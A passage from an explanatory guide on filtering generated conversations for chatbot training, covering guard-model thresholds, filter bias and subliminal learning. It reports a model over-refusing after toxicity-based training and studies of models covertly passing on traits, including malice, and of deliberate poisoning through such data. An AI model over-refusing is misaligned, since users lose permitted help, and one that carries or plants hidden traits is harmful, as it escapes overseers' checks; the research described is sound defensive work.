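| Stricter | 97% | 15% | 16,640 | 12% | 83,360 | 60 |

As the filter gets stricter, it discards more harmless conversations for each additional harmful one it removes. Moving from the looser setting to the original removes 400 more harmful conversations and discards about ten harmless ones for each. Moving from the original to the stricter setting removes another 140 and discards 70 harmless ones for each.

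How much this matters depends on how hard the harmless conversations are to replace. Generating replacements for the 4,900 in the example would cost about $49, at about a cent each, so a strict threshold makes sense for generated text unless the filter's mistakes fall mainly on particular groups or subjects. Real conversations about gas leaks are harder to replace, so the retailer should use a looser threshold for them and have someone read what the filter flags.

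The result also depends on how common harmful text is. If 20% of the conversations were harmful, as might happen with role-play logs, 82% of those the same filter removed would be harmful. If only 0.02% were harmful, about the rate at which OpenAI's moderation service flagged the answers in Alpaca, the filter would remove 18 harmful conversations and 4,999 harmless ones.

Published test results can give a team the wrong expectations because they depend on how a model's labels are counted. In *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) tested 14 guard models on 79,331 short English texts, 54.7% of which were unsafe. When they counted Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label as unsafe, its 4-billion-parameter version caught 83.97% of the unsafe texts, and 68.79% of its flags were right. When they counted the label as safe, it caught only 46.75%, but 89.12% of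 its flags were right.

These figures imply that the stricter setting flagged about 46% of the harmless texts. At that rate, it would remove 45,000 harmless conversations from the 100,000 in the example, and fewer than 4% of the conversations it removed would be harmful. Ordinary conversations would probably cause fewer false alarms. All the harmless texts in the test came from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection for studying toxic language, and they were labelled harmless solely because Perspective had scored them at 0.5 or below.

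### Sending uncertain cases to people

Ren and colleagues show how a small team can choose which conversations to review by hand. They had 43,851 excerpts from conversations with Replika, a companion chatbot, that users had posted on Reddit. Three language models labelled every excerpt, and another three then labelled the 8,666 that at least two of the first three had labelled unsafe. One researcher read the 1,595 excerpts that four of the six models had labelled unsafe, where the labels disagreed most, and 700 that five or six had labelled unsafe. Together, these made up about 5% of the collection.

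A team with only one filter can apply it at two thresholds. With the table's figures, it could remove the 2,380 conversations flagged at the looser setting, keep the 83,360 that pass the stricter one and have people read the 14,260 in between. If the readers made no mistakes, 60 harmful conversations would remain and 980 harmless ones would be lost. But reading them would take 238 hours at a minute each, while generating 14,260 replacements would cost about $143. Reading is worth the time mainly for human conversations, or for generated ones on subjects where mistakes are dangerous.

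People should also read a sample of the conversations the filter kept. Nobody read the 35,185 Replika conversations that got fewer than two votes in the first round, so Ren and colleagues can't tell how many harmful ones their models missed.

Such a sample has to be fairly large. If 200 of 93,300 conversations are harmful, someone who reads 500 at random has a 34% chance of finding none. A team that finds none could be 95% confident only that fewer than 0.6% of the conversations, or about 560, are harmful. The team would have to read about 1,400 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Reading extra conversations that score just below the threshold usually turns up mistakes sooner, but it can't replace the random sample, because some harmful text gets a very low score.

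### Regenerating rejected conversations

Removing conversations can change the mix of topics, since a filter is likely to reject more complaints than delivery questions. Generating a replacement from the same prompt restores the mix. In the example, the team would have to generate about 107,200 conversations for 100,000 to pass. About 214 of those 100,000 would be harmful, the same proportion as when rejected conversations are removed without being replaced.

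That calculation assumes that every prompt is equally likely to produce harmful text. Suppose instead that one prompt, perhaps for a customer who threatens the agent, leads to a harmful conversation 90% of the time. Of 100 conversations from that prompt, the filter would pass about 9 harmful and 9 or 10 harmless ones. If the team keeps regenerating until 100 conversations pass, about 49 of them will be harmful, because each attempt gives the filter another chance to make a mistake. A program should stop after two or three attempts and flag the prompt for someone to rewrite.

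Checking for harm during generation wastes less text than checking finished conversations, because a team can regenerate one message instead of the whole conversation. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) uses a program to check whether each message from a simulated user fits the persona and the situation before sending it to the chatbot. A team could check for harm at the same point.

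### Keeping the least toxic of several candidates

A team can also generate several candidates for each prompt and keep the one with the lowest toxicity score. Shimabucoro, Ruder and colleagues (2024), in *LLM See, LLM Do*, tested this on two models that are now old, Llama 2 7B and Mixtral. They used openings from RealToxicityPrompts, many of which invite an offensive continuation. They fine-tuned each model on the selected texts, then scored the toxicity of its worst continuation for each opening on a scale of 0 to 100 and averaged these scores.

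Training on the least toxic candidates from a single source model lowered Llama 2 7B's score from 71.7 to 50.7, and using candidates from five source models lowered it to 42.7. Mixtral's score fell from 65.2 to 43.2 with one source model and to 42.5 with five. The selection caused these drops, since training on randomly chosen candidates lowered Llama 2's score only to 68.1 or 70.5 and raised Mixtral's to 70.3 or 72.6.

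The drop is large, but Shimabucoro and colleagues used a toxicity score both to choose the training texts and to measure the result, so the models may partly have learned to avoid whatever it rates as toxic. In one example, the model continued an angry political rant before training, but afterwards it replied that it can't produce profanity or insults. That reply gets a low toxicity score, but a help desk chatbot that lectures angry customers would be useless.

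Later developers have used safety scores in training without building a fixed dataset. The Qwen team used Qwen3Guard's judgments as feedback during reinforcement learning, and reports that the model became much safer while staying about as helpful. In a dataset of conversations, always keeping the least toxic candidate favours calm customers, just as keeping the most likeable one does. Scoring only the agent's replies reduces this bias.

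### Training filters on generated harmful text

Harmful examples are scarce in some categories, so developers would like to generate them for training filters too. Results so far are mixed.

In *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*, Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025) studied a related task, detoxification, which means rewriting an offensive sentence politely. They trained the same small model on pairs of toxic and neutral sentences, with the toxic half written either by people or by one of several language models. Trained on human data, the model scored 0.481 on a combined measure of politeness, preserved meaning and fluency. Trained on generated data, it scored 0.428 to 0.459 when the neutral sentences came from the same collection as the human data, and 0.322 to 0.362 when the language models started from negative film reviews.

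The researchers blame the source models' narrow range of insults. One model used the same swear word 15,413 times, whereas the most common one in the human data appeared 6,080 times. But vocabulary is probably not the whole explanation. One of the sets made from film reviews had 386 different insults, almost as many as the 390 in the human data, yet scored only 0.338. The score for preserved meaning fell sharply with the reviews, so those pairs may have been badly matched.

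*ToxiLab* (2024) reports better results for detecting harmful text. A small classifier's F1 score for sexual text was 0.534 with examples from a standard open model and 0.835 with examples from the study's improved generators. For hate speech, the score rose from 0.608 to 0.672, slightly above the 0.628 with examples from GPT-4. For self-harm, it never exceeded 0.593 with the open models' examples, but adding GPT-written examples raised it to 0.788. These comparisons are between generators, so they don't show whether human examples would have worked better.

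Liao and colleagues made CompanionGuard by fine-tuning Llama Guard 3, an older guard model from Meta, on 16,846 examples from their generated dialogues. On the real Replika conversations collected by Ren and colleagues, CompanionGuard's F1 score for unsafe text was 59.32 out of 100, compared with 30.35 for the original model. Training on generated dialogues clearly improved detection in real ones, though the score is still weak for a filter used alone. In SynBullying, by contrast, adding generated bullying chats to human ones barely changed the detector's performance.

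Current guard models are already trained on a mixture of human-labelled and generated examples. Qwen used 1.19 million, including pairs such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", so that the model wouldn't associate the word "make" with harm. Generated examples can fill rare categories, but a team should test the filter on harmful text written by people, because a generated test set may contain the same few insults as the training data.

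### The closure of Perspective

Perspective, the free toxicity scorer run by Google's Jigsaw unit, closes on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw will not directly help users move to another tool, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. It stopped accepting requests from new users in February.

The effect on research is considerable. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Researchers often called a text toxic if its score was above a fixed threshold such as 0.5 or 0.7. A score of 0.7 doesn't mean that 70% of readers would object, and Jigsaw calibrated the scores on a collection in which half the texts were toxic, unlike nearly any real dataset. These thresholds have no fixed meaning outside Perspective, so a team that keeps 0.7 when it switches to another classifier may remove far more or far less text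 than before.

The team should instead label some of its own conversations by hand and use them to choose a threshold for the new tool that gives an acceptable balance between harmful conversations caught and false alarms. If 2% of conversations are harmful, a random sample of 5,000 would contain only about 100 harmful ones. Sampling more heavily from high-scoring conversations is quicker, as long as the team corrects for this when calculating the rates. A team that still has access to Perspective can also score the same sample with both tools before the end of the month.

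Comparisons with older studies were unreliable even before the closure because Jigsaw sometimes retrained Perspective without announcing it. Hartmann and colleagues report that when another group rescored RealToxicityPrompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, which reduced the number of toxic prompts by 49%. Perspective also read only the first 501 characters of a text, so its score for a long conversation reflected just the opening.

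After Perspective closes, nobody will be able to score a new dataset with it and compare the results with, for example, the few toxic cases that Jandaghi and colleagues found in their generated conversations. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. A researcher can run a new classifier on the same texts and see how its scores correspond to Perspective's. This helps with datasets in the archive, but it can't show how Perspective would have scored a new text.

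The most common replacements have problems too. Detoxify, an open classifier that Zhao and colleagues also used on WildChat, was trained on Jigsaw's data and tends to label any swearing as toxic. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but OpenAI can change the model behind it, just as Jigsaw changed Perspective. An open guard model is safer in this respect because a team can download it and keep the exact version. The team should also save the wording of the policy it gives the model, since changing the wording can change the labels.

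### Guard models in December 2026

Some current guard models have a built-in list of harms. Qwen3Guard comes in three sizes, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and covers 119 languages and dialects. *llama-3.1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3* describes NVIDIA's model of that name, which labels users' messages and chatbots' replies under 23 categories in nine languages. NVIDIA's *Llama-Guard-4-12B* describes Meta's Llama Guard 4, which also checks images and lists the categories that a text violates.

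Other models let the developer write the policy. Besides Shieldstral, these include the model in NVIDIA's *Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B* and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which reasons about a written policy before deciding. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends this approach for new or subtle harms, for developers with few examples, and for tasks where speed matters less. It suits dataset filtering because no user is waiting for an answer. Shieldstral fits on a single graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory. Mistral's *Shieldstral 1.0* (2026) gives its limit as 32,000 tokens, which is enough for most conversations but not for the longest role-play logs.

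The makers' own tests show how much a filter's measured accuracy depends on the definition of harm. On users' messages in ToxicChat, the largest Qwen3Guard had an F1 of 82.8 when Qwen counted "controversial" as safe and 68.9 when it counted the label as unsafe. On Aegis, another test, the model scored 76.0 with the label counted as safe and 91.4 with it counted as unsafe. Qwen's published average uses whichever setting was better on each test, which a developer with unlabelled data can't know in advance. In OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, models had to apply several policies to a text at once. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model got every label right for 46.3% of texts and the smaller one for 43.6%, compared with 43.2% for the much larger GPT-5 Thinking.

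Liao and colleagues provide the hardest recent test of filters on conversations, using 857 examples from their generated companion dialogues. F1 is misleading on this test because 62% of the examples are unsafe. A filter that flagged everything would have an F1 of 76 out of 100, and the best model scored only 79. The share of unsafe examples caught and the share of safe examples wrongly flagged, both calculated from the published accuracy and F1, are more informative.

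| Model | Unsafe examples caught | Safe examples wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82% | 44% |
| CompanionGuard | 74% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 71% | 36% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 47% | 33% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20 billion parameters | 46% | 19% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 23% | 9% |

The researchers gave their written policy to gpt-oss-safeguard and to three general-purpose models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 3 did better with their own definitions, so the table gives those results. The test favours CompanionGuard, which was trained on similar dialogues, and perhaps Claude Sonnet 5, which supplied the labels. The test is also unusually difficult, because many safe examples stop just before the chatbot does something wrong. Much of the harm is behaviour such as manipulation or control,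 so a filter that only has to find sexual text or threats should do better.

Ren and colleagues tested 20 general-purpose models on the real Replika conversations. The models chose the correct label out of nine between 26% and 86% of the time, with GPT-4o the most accurate and Llama 3 8B the least. Most models had trouble identifying manipulation and tended to flag harmless chats. The selection of conversations exaggerates how often models flag harmless chats. At least four of six small models, including Llama 3 8B, had called each conversation unsafe before anyone read it, so these models had already misclassified most of the harmless ones in the test.

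The retailer's conversations are very different from either test. It could label 300 of its real conversations by hand, including every one in which a customer swears or reports a danger, and try two or three guard models on them. This would take a day or two and be more informative than any published ranking.

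## What filters wrongly remove and what they cannot detect

A filter's overall error rate can hide large differences between groups of people. If a filter wrongly flags 2% of all harmless conversations but 10% of those that mention a gay couple, the finished dataset will contain too few harmless conversations that mention gay couples. A source model can also pass some traits to a model trained on its conversations through text in which a reader finds nothing wrong, and changing the filter's threshold cannot fix this.

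### Flag rates by group

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested seven systems on English sentences from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The sentences mentioned people's gender or the part of the world they come from. Four systems were filters that developers use to clean the web text that language models first learn from: a list of slurs (HateBase), a list of sexual words (the Shutterstock list) and two classifiers (Dolma's and HateBERT). The other three were guard models. The table shows the share of sentences about each group that each system flagged, with Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label counted as a flag.

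| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateBase slur list | 5.7% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Shutterstock list | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| Dolma classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% | 23.5% | 25.5% |
| HateBERT | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

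The percentages are high because they cover only the 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged, so the differences between groups are more informative. All three guard models and the list of sexual words flagged sentences about transgender people and women more often. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard agreed more closely with the word list than with Llama Guard, so they may be reacting largely to sexual vocabulary.

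A higher flag rate doesn't prove that a system is unfair, because the sentences may differ. If more of the web's sentences about transgender people come from pornography, a careful human would flag more of them too. For example, the Shutterstock list flagged 99.3% of sentences that mention Central America and Llama Guard flagged 95.9%, but Dolma's classifier flagged 8.1%. Nearly all of those sentences contain a listed sexual word, so they probably come from a narrow kind of web page. They are weak evidence of how Llama Guard would treat an ordinary sentence about Honduras.

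Stranisci and colleagues had two linguistics students read 500 sentences and decide whether to remove each one, to find out how many flags were mistakes. The students would have kept 88.5% of the sentences flagged by the filters and 91.3% of those flagged by the guard models. Dolma's classifier flagged a sentence that explains how to examine a wart, which a student wanted to keep because people with warts might need the information.

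These results do not establish that nine out of ten flags are mistakes. The researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed, and these are harder to judge than most. The students agreed with each other on 85% of decisions, but their agreement score was only a moderate 0.46 after correcting for chance. They also weighed the harm of keeping a sentence against the harm of losing it, so they could keep a sentence they disliked. Finally, the test used single sentences from web pages. In a dialogue, the surrounding turns might clear up some of the mistakes and cause others.

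Unequal flag rates don't always change a dataset much. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) examined web sentences that name people found in Wikidata, a public database. The Shutterstock list removed 4.2% of the sentences about Western women and 2.3% of those about Western men. The samples had about 26 mentions of Western women for every 100 of Western men before filtering and about 25.5 afterwards, so the imbalance grew only slightly. Some filters had the opposite effect. One that keeps only pages resembling a collection of approved web pages removed 44.6% of the sentences about Western men and 33.1% of those about Western women.

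### Identity words, coded hate and dialect

Classifiers often treat the name of a group as evidence of abuse, because abusive messages in their training data often contain it. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Lost in Moderation* on five commercial moderation tools, from OpenAI, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Jigsaw. They replaced a word for a minority in a sentence with one for the corresponding majority and compared the two scores, which run from 0 to 1. The word "gay" raised the score by 0.24 on average, enough to push many harmless sentences over a threshold. The effect varied by group, and words for Latin American people usually lowered the score.

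A tool that relies on such words also misses hate that doesn't use them. Amazon's tool, one of the two most consistent in the study, wrongly flagged 44.2% of the harmless posts in HateXplain, a collection of short, often explicit posts, and missed 20.0% of the hateful ones. ToxiGen contains machine-written statements that mostly avoid slurs, including one that ties a person's worth to the amount of melanin in their skin. On ToxiGen, the tool wrongly flagged only 7.2% of the harmless statements but missed 51.9% of the hateful ones.

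At worst, a tool flags nearly every statement about a group. Google's tool labelled 385 of 400 ToxiGen statements about Jewish people as toxic, although only half of them were.

Hartmann and colleagues also read about 2,000 of the tools' mistakes. Depending on the tool, 6% to 27% of the wrongly flagged texts were neutral sentences that contained an identity word. Another 6% to 9% were counter-speech (replies that argue against hate), and 1% to 7% were in dialect. They judged 2% to 13% of the supposed false alarms to be hateful after all, so the published labels also contain errors. These tests date from 2024, and the companies may have changed their tools since.

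Wrongly removing counter-speech is a particular problem for dialogue datasets. Developers add collections such as ProsocialDialog and UNIWIZ because their assistant replies argue against harmful remarks. A reply such as "Most Muslims have nothing to do with terrorism" contains two words that a crude filter associates with abuse. If the filter removes it, the chatbot loses an example of how to disagree with a prejudiced user.

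Dialect causes filtering mistakes even in English, the language with the most training data. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reviews a study in which classifiers labelled tweets in African American English as offensive up to twice as often as other tweets. Part of the bias came from the people who labelled the training data. Labellers called fewer tweets offensive when the researchers told them which dialect each tweet was probably in.

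Sabadin and colleagues argue that filters both raise false alarms and miss harm because they judge a message by its vocabulary instead of by what it is used to do. "Don't tell your mum about our chats" is a warning sign when an unknown adult sends it to a child, but harmless when an older sister is planning a surprise present. They tested how well five open systems could tell harmful messages from similar-looking harmless ones in eleven languages. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system did worse than an individual native speaker. The more capable systems did better in nine of the languages but were near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written with Latin letters, so a retailer with customers in several languages should check its filter in each one.

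### Reclaimed slurs

Members of a group sometimes use slurs for that group among themselves to express affection or pride. These reclaimed slurs are hard for filters to judge because the same word can be friendly or hateful. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight language models, four of them built for moderation, on 300 social media posts that each contained one of three slurs and had been labelled by members of the targeted communities. Always answering "reclaimed" would have been correct for about 59% of the posts. Only two models did better, and only when the prompt defined reclaimed and hateful use.

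WildGuard, a guard model, flagged all the reclaimed uses and nearly all the hateful ones. The test was somewhat unfair because WildGuard's makers designed it to judge requests to a chatbot, and the researchers gave it standalone posts. But a developer who filters chat logs with such a model would lose every friendly use of these words.

Telling a model that reclaimed slurs are acceptable helped only partly. When Chance and Chang added a sentence saying this to the policy of ShieldGemma, Google's guard model, its F1 score for recognising reclaimed use rose from 0.45 to 0.64. However, the model gave lower harm scores to hateful posts as well as reclaimed ones, so it would also let more abuse through.

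People don't agree about these posts either. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026), the study that produced the labels, 21 members of the targeted communities answered questions about posts containing a slur against their own group. Their agreement was not much better than chance, with scores between 0.06 and 0.21 depending on the slur. In interviews, they traced their views to their own experiences with the words. A team that asks one gay colleague whether a removal was right will therefore get only that person's opinion. Reclaimed slurs are rare in help-desk logs but probably more common in logs from companion and role-play apps.

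### How filtering can increase bias

A filter can lower a dataset's total amount of harmful text while raising its share in the conversations about one group. Suppose that a share h of the group's conversations is harmful, and that the filter catches a share c of these and wrongly flags a share f of the harmless ones. After filtering, the harmful share is

h(1 − c) / [h(1 − c) + (1 − h)(1 − f)]

This is larger than h whenever f is larger than c. Filtering therefore raises the harmful share of the conversations about a group if the filter is more likely to remove the harmless ones than the harmful ones. That can happen when the harmless conversations name the group and the harmful ones are polite.

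Suppose that 400 of the appliance retailer's conversations mention a customer's same-sex partner. In 20 of them, the agent is courteous but keeps asking for proof that the couple live together. A filter that reacts to the word "gay" removes 30% of the 380 harmless conversations but only 10% of the 20 bad ones. That leaves 266 harmless conversations and 18 bad ones, so the bad share rises from 5.0% to 6.3%. The chatbot also has 114 fewer examples of normal treatment of these customers to learn from.

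Removing good examples can do harm even if no bad ones remain, because the chatbot then learns from fewer examples of how a group writes. Stranisci and colleagues cite earlier work in which removing text with identity markers made a language model worse at handling the affected community's language.

Replacing the removed conversations with generated ones may not help. If the team uses a general prompt, the source model will generate the kinds of customers it usually does, and the models that Amidei and colleagues tested generated no Muslim characters and almost no Black ones. The prompt for each replacement should therefore specify the same kind of customer as in the removed conversation.

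### Checking what a filter removed

The most direct check is to compare how often the filter flags harmless text about different groups. The retailer could take 300 harmless conversations and make two versions of each that differ only in whether a woman mentions her husband or her wife. Only pairs in which the two versions get different verdicts can show a difference in treatment. Suppose the filter flags only the "wife" version in 12 pairs and only the "husband" version in 3. If the filter treated both alike, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 3.5% of the time, so the team would have good reason to suspect a bias.

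Pairs work less well for dialect, because changing a few words doesn't turn standard English into African American English. Speakers of the dialect should write those versions, or the team should use real messages its staff have already judged harmless.

HateCheck, a public test set that Sabadin and colleagues describe, includes pairs of hateful and harmless sentences that share a slur or a swear word. In one pair, a swear word emphasises praise for an idea in one sentence and expresses contempt for women in the other. When HateCheck's creators tested four systems in 2021, the systems were almost perfect on harmless swearing but correctly classified only about 18% to 40% of the harmless reclaimed slurs.

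The team should also compare how much harmful content the filter misses in each group. Sabadin and colleagues found that when researchers count only false alarms, the language a system handles worst can seem to get the fairest treatment. For example, a filter that never flags anything in Arabic has no false alarms, but it gives Arabic speakers no protection.

These tests use text that the team chose, so someone also needs to read what the filter actually removed. Two people could read the same random sample of 200 removed conversations, mixed with 100 that the filter kept so that they don't know which were removed. If they find that 120 of the 200 were harmless, the share of harmless conversations among all removals is probably between 53% and 67%. The sample may include only three or four conversations about a small group, so the team should add an extra sample for each group it is concerned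 about.

The results usually suggest how to fix the filter. If one listed word causes most of the mistakes, the team can remove it from the list. If a guard model causes them, the team can reword its policy or try another model, then repeat the comparison for both false alarms and missed harm. Harmless human conversations that the filter removed should go back into the dataset.

### Traits with no sign in the text

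These checks depend on a reader recognising harmful conversations. In subliminal learning, a model trained on another model's text picks up a trait of that model, even though the text shows no sign of it. Cloud, Le and colleagues described this in 2025 and published the work in *Nature* in April 2026.

In the basic experiment, researchers tell a source model that it loves owls, then ask it to continue short lists of numbers. It might answer "654, 823, 571". A program discards every answer that contains anything except numbers in the required format. They then fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining answers, without the instruction about owls. When asked for its favourite animal, this copy names the owl much more often than before, although nothing in its fine-tuning data mentions an animal.

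Cloud and colleagues found that harmful behaviour can pass in the same way. Their source model had become broadly malicious after training on insecure code, and a copy trained on filtered numbers from the source model also gave malicious answers. A safety filter offers no protection against this because no guard model would flag a list of numbers.

The effect appeared mainly when both models shared a base, the original model before any fine-tuning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) report in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that it was reliable with several of OpenAI's models but inconsistent with open ones. Most of the effect also disappeared when Cloud and colleagues shuffled the numbers across all the answers, which suggests that the trait wasn't carried by a few numbers the model used often.

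Part of the explanation is mathematical. Suppose that two copies of a model start with the same parameters, θ₀, and that acquiring a trait changes the source model's parameters by a small amount, δ. For any prompt, this changes its outputs by about Jδ, where J is a table of how much each output responds to each parameter. If training reduces the squared difference between the two models' outputs, its first small step moves the second copy in the direction JᵀJδ. To see whether that direction agrees with δ, multiply the two:

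δᵀ(JᵀJδ) = ‖Jδ‖² ≥ 0

The result can't be negative, so the step never moves the second copy away from the source model, whatever the prompt is about. This simplified version of the argument by Cloud and colleagues covers only small changes and models with a shared starting point. In a model with a different base, the same parameter change would have an unrelated effect.

The argument doesn't explain how training on numbers can pass on a love of owls. One proposal is that a model's tokens are entangled, so making "owl" more likely also makes certain numbers more likely. Another is that the transfer depends on rare points in a sequence where source models with different preferences would choose different numbers. Excluding those points from training eliminated the effect. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that the instruction to love owls acts like a fixed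 shift in the source model's internal activity, which the trained model learns to reproduce.

These explanations may all be partly right, and the answer may differ between models. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, replaced the source model's numbers with random ones that had the same overall frequencies but no meaningful order. This preserved 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia, a family of very small models, and 5% to 36% in the larger OLMo models.

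### Is it only a side effect of small adapters?

Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is a fragile side effect of a common shortcut in fine-tuning. Instead of changing all of a model's parameters, developers often train a small addition to them, called a LoRA adapter. For a table of parameters W₀, the adapted version is

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

Training changes only the narrow tables B and A, and α sets the strength of the addition. The rank, r, sets the adapter's size. If W₀ has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it contains 16 million parameters, but a rank-8 adapter has only 64,000.

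In Nief and colleagues' experiments with 10,000 lists of numbers, the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks. A preference for cats passed best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64, while a preference for dolphins didn't pass at all. The effect disappeared when they fine-tuned all the parameters.

The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction a model receives before a conversation. Qwen's default system prompt tells the model that it is Qwen and a helpful assistant. One model was trained with this prompt on numbers from a source that favored wolves. After training, it named wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the prompt, up from 8.9% before training, and in 12.9% without the prompt. Another model, trained with a prompt that called it ChatGPT, named wolves 97.9% of the time with that prompt and 0.9% of the time with Qwen's.

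This dependence gives a chatbot's users little protection, because developers normally train and run a chatbot with the same system prompt. It is more likely to mislead testers, who could leave the prompt out and conclude that no trait had passed.

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) overturned the main claim about adapters five months later. Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, for every adapter, but small adapters need a higher one. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate for each adapter size, the smallest adapters passed on the preference most strongly. With about 25,800 lists from a source that preferred cats, a model with a rank-1 adapter named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned model.

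Full fine-tuning needed more data, but with 500,000 different lists it also passed on the preference strongly. Tang and colleagues also found the effect in a fully fine-tuned Pythia model. Repeating a small dataset was much less effective than adding new examples. In models with large adapters, forty passes over 10,000 lists had less effect than two passes over 25,800.

Feng and colleagues suggest that a model with many free parameters and little data can memorise each list separately. A small adapter has too few parameters for that, and a huge dataset makes it impractical, so the model instead learns a simple change that accounts for all the lists at once, which may be a love of cats. The explanation fits their results, but they haven't tested it directly.

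Their figures show how strong the effect can be rather than how strong it usually is, because for each adapter they reported the learning rate that gave the strongest preference among those that still produced coherent text. Their results don't contradict the finding about system prompts, since they tested each model with the prompt it was trained with. They also warn that direct questions can miss a trait. Many of their models answered "Qwen" when asked for a favourite animal but mentioned the source model's favourite in answers to everyday questions.

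Small teams tend to use small adapters because these are cheap to train, but hidden traits pass most easily in that setting.

### Transfer between different models

If traits never passed between models with different bases, using a source model with a different base would solve the problem completely. Two studies of number lists and ordinary answers support the view that traits don't pass between bases. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* reports tests in both directions between Qwen and OLMo models with about 7 billion parameters. In six attempts to pass on a love of cats, dogs or tigers, the preference increased by at most 1.3 percentage points, and in four it weakened.

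*Beyond Owls* (2026) tested a skill instead of a preference. The researchers trained a Qwen model to count letters in words, then had it answer unrelated everyday instructions. A second copy of the original Qwen model became better at counting letters after training on those answers. NVIDIA's Nemotron, which has a different base, scored 9.5% on letter counting after training on the same answers, compared with 9.3% for a copy trained on answers from an ordinary Qwen model. Nemotron could learn the skill, since direct training brought its score to 80.9%.

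Tang and colleagues nevertheless found transfer between different base models. They trained thousands of small models on number lists from sources with a favourite animal, and compared them with control models trained on lists from sources without one. The table gives the share of runs in which the trained model had a stronger preference for the animal than any control, and the median increase in preference in those runs.

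| Relation between source and trained model | Runs above every control | Median increase, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting parameters, different order of original training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting parameters and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Even 14% is far more than chance would produce, so a shared base isn't necessary. But the increase is small when the models differ, and the Pythia models in most of these experiments have only 160 million parameters. The strongest cases between different Pythia models often came after the models had trained so long that they got worse at ordinary language. The results from Qwen, OLMo and Nemotron are therefore compatible with these results. An effect of one or two points could easily go unnoticed in a few runs with larger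 models.

Transfer is stronger when a developer trains on both the source model's text and the probabilities it gives to every possible next token. Tang and colleagues found that a preference for bears passed this way in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. The probabilities can reflect this preference even where the text never mentions bears, so a filter that checks only the text can't remove it. Most companies that sell access to a source model provide little more than the text, so this mainly concerns developers who run the source model themselves.

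Ordinary sentences can also carry more information about a model's preferences than numbers can. In experiments on phantom transfer, a source model with a preference, such as for the United Kingdom, answers everyday instructions. A language model that knows about the preference then removes every answer in which it detects a hint of it. Models built on a different base model still acquired the preference from the remaining answers. Feng and colleagues report that later investigations found subtle traces of the preference in those answers, and that both people and language models could often identify these traces. This transfer may be ordinary learning from hints that the filter missed, so a better filter might reduce it. Conversations have at least as much room for such hints as these answers do.

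Feng and colleagues also found that a biased model could pass on a preference without writing any text, just by selecting which existing replies another model learned from. The selection favoured replies that fitted the bias, so the result doesn't show that an ordinary safety filter has the same effect.

### What this means for choosing a source model

If two source models write equally good conversations, the safer choice is the one built on a different base model from the model being trained. Developers should check each model's documentation for its base, because companies often build differently named chatbots on the same open model. A different base makes hidden transfer much weaker but may not prevent it.

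A source model can pass on only what the trained model doesn't already have, so a model picks up little from its own ordinary replies. The risk is greater when someone has fine-tuned the source model for another purpose or given it a strong personality through its prompt, as in the owl experiment. Developers routinely do the latter when they ask a model to play a character. If the retailer generated conversations with a copy of its chatbot's base model, it would be prudent to keep the prompt for the agent's side plain, although nobody has shown that a help-desk persona passes on anything harmful.

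Avoiding a shared base is only one consideration in choosing a source model. Researchers have mostly demonstrated hidden transfer with favourite animals and similar preferences, and it is unclear whether prejudice against a group of people passes as easily. Visible biases, by contrast, pass between any two models because the trained model can learn them from the words. A fairer source model that shares the chatbot's base is therefore a better choice than one that gives every engineer a man's name.

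The amount of text matters too. Most of the experiments with lists of numbers used at least 10,000 examples and no human text. The retailer plans to add about 200 generated conversations to thousands of human ones, which makes strong hidden transfer unlikely. However, the experiments don't establish a safe limit, and a conversation contains far more text than a list of numbers.

Someone could also use the effect deliberately, so a team should be wary of generated datasets whose source model is unknown. It should record each conversation's source model and prompt so that it can remove all the text from one source if the chatbot later behaves oddly. A dataset that caused no trouble in one project may cause trouble in another, because the same text can have little effect with one training method and a strong effect with another.

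## Choosing the generated share and its effect on bias

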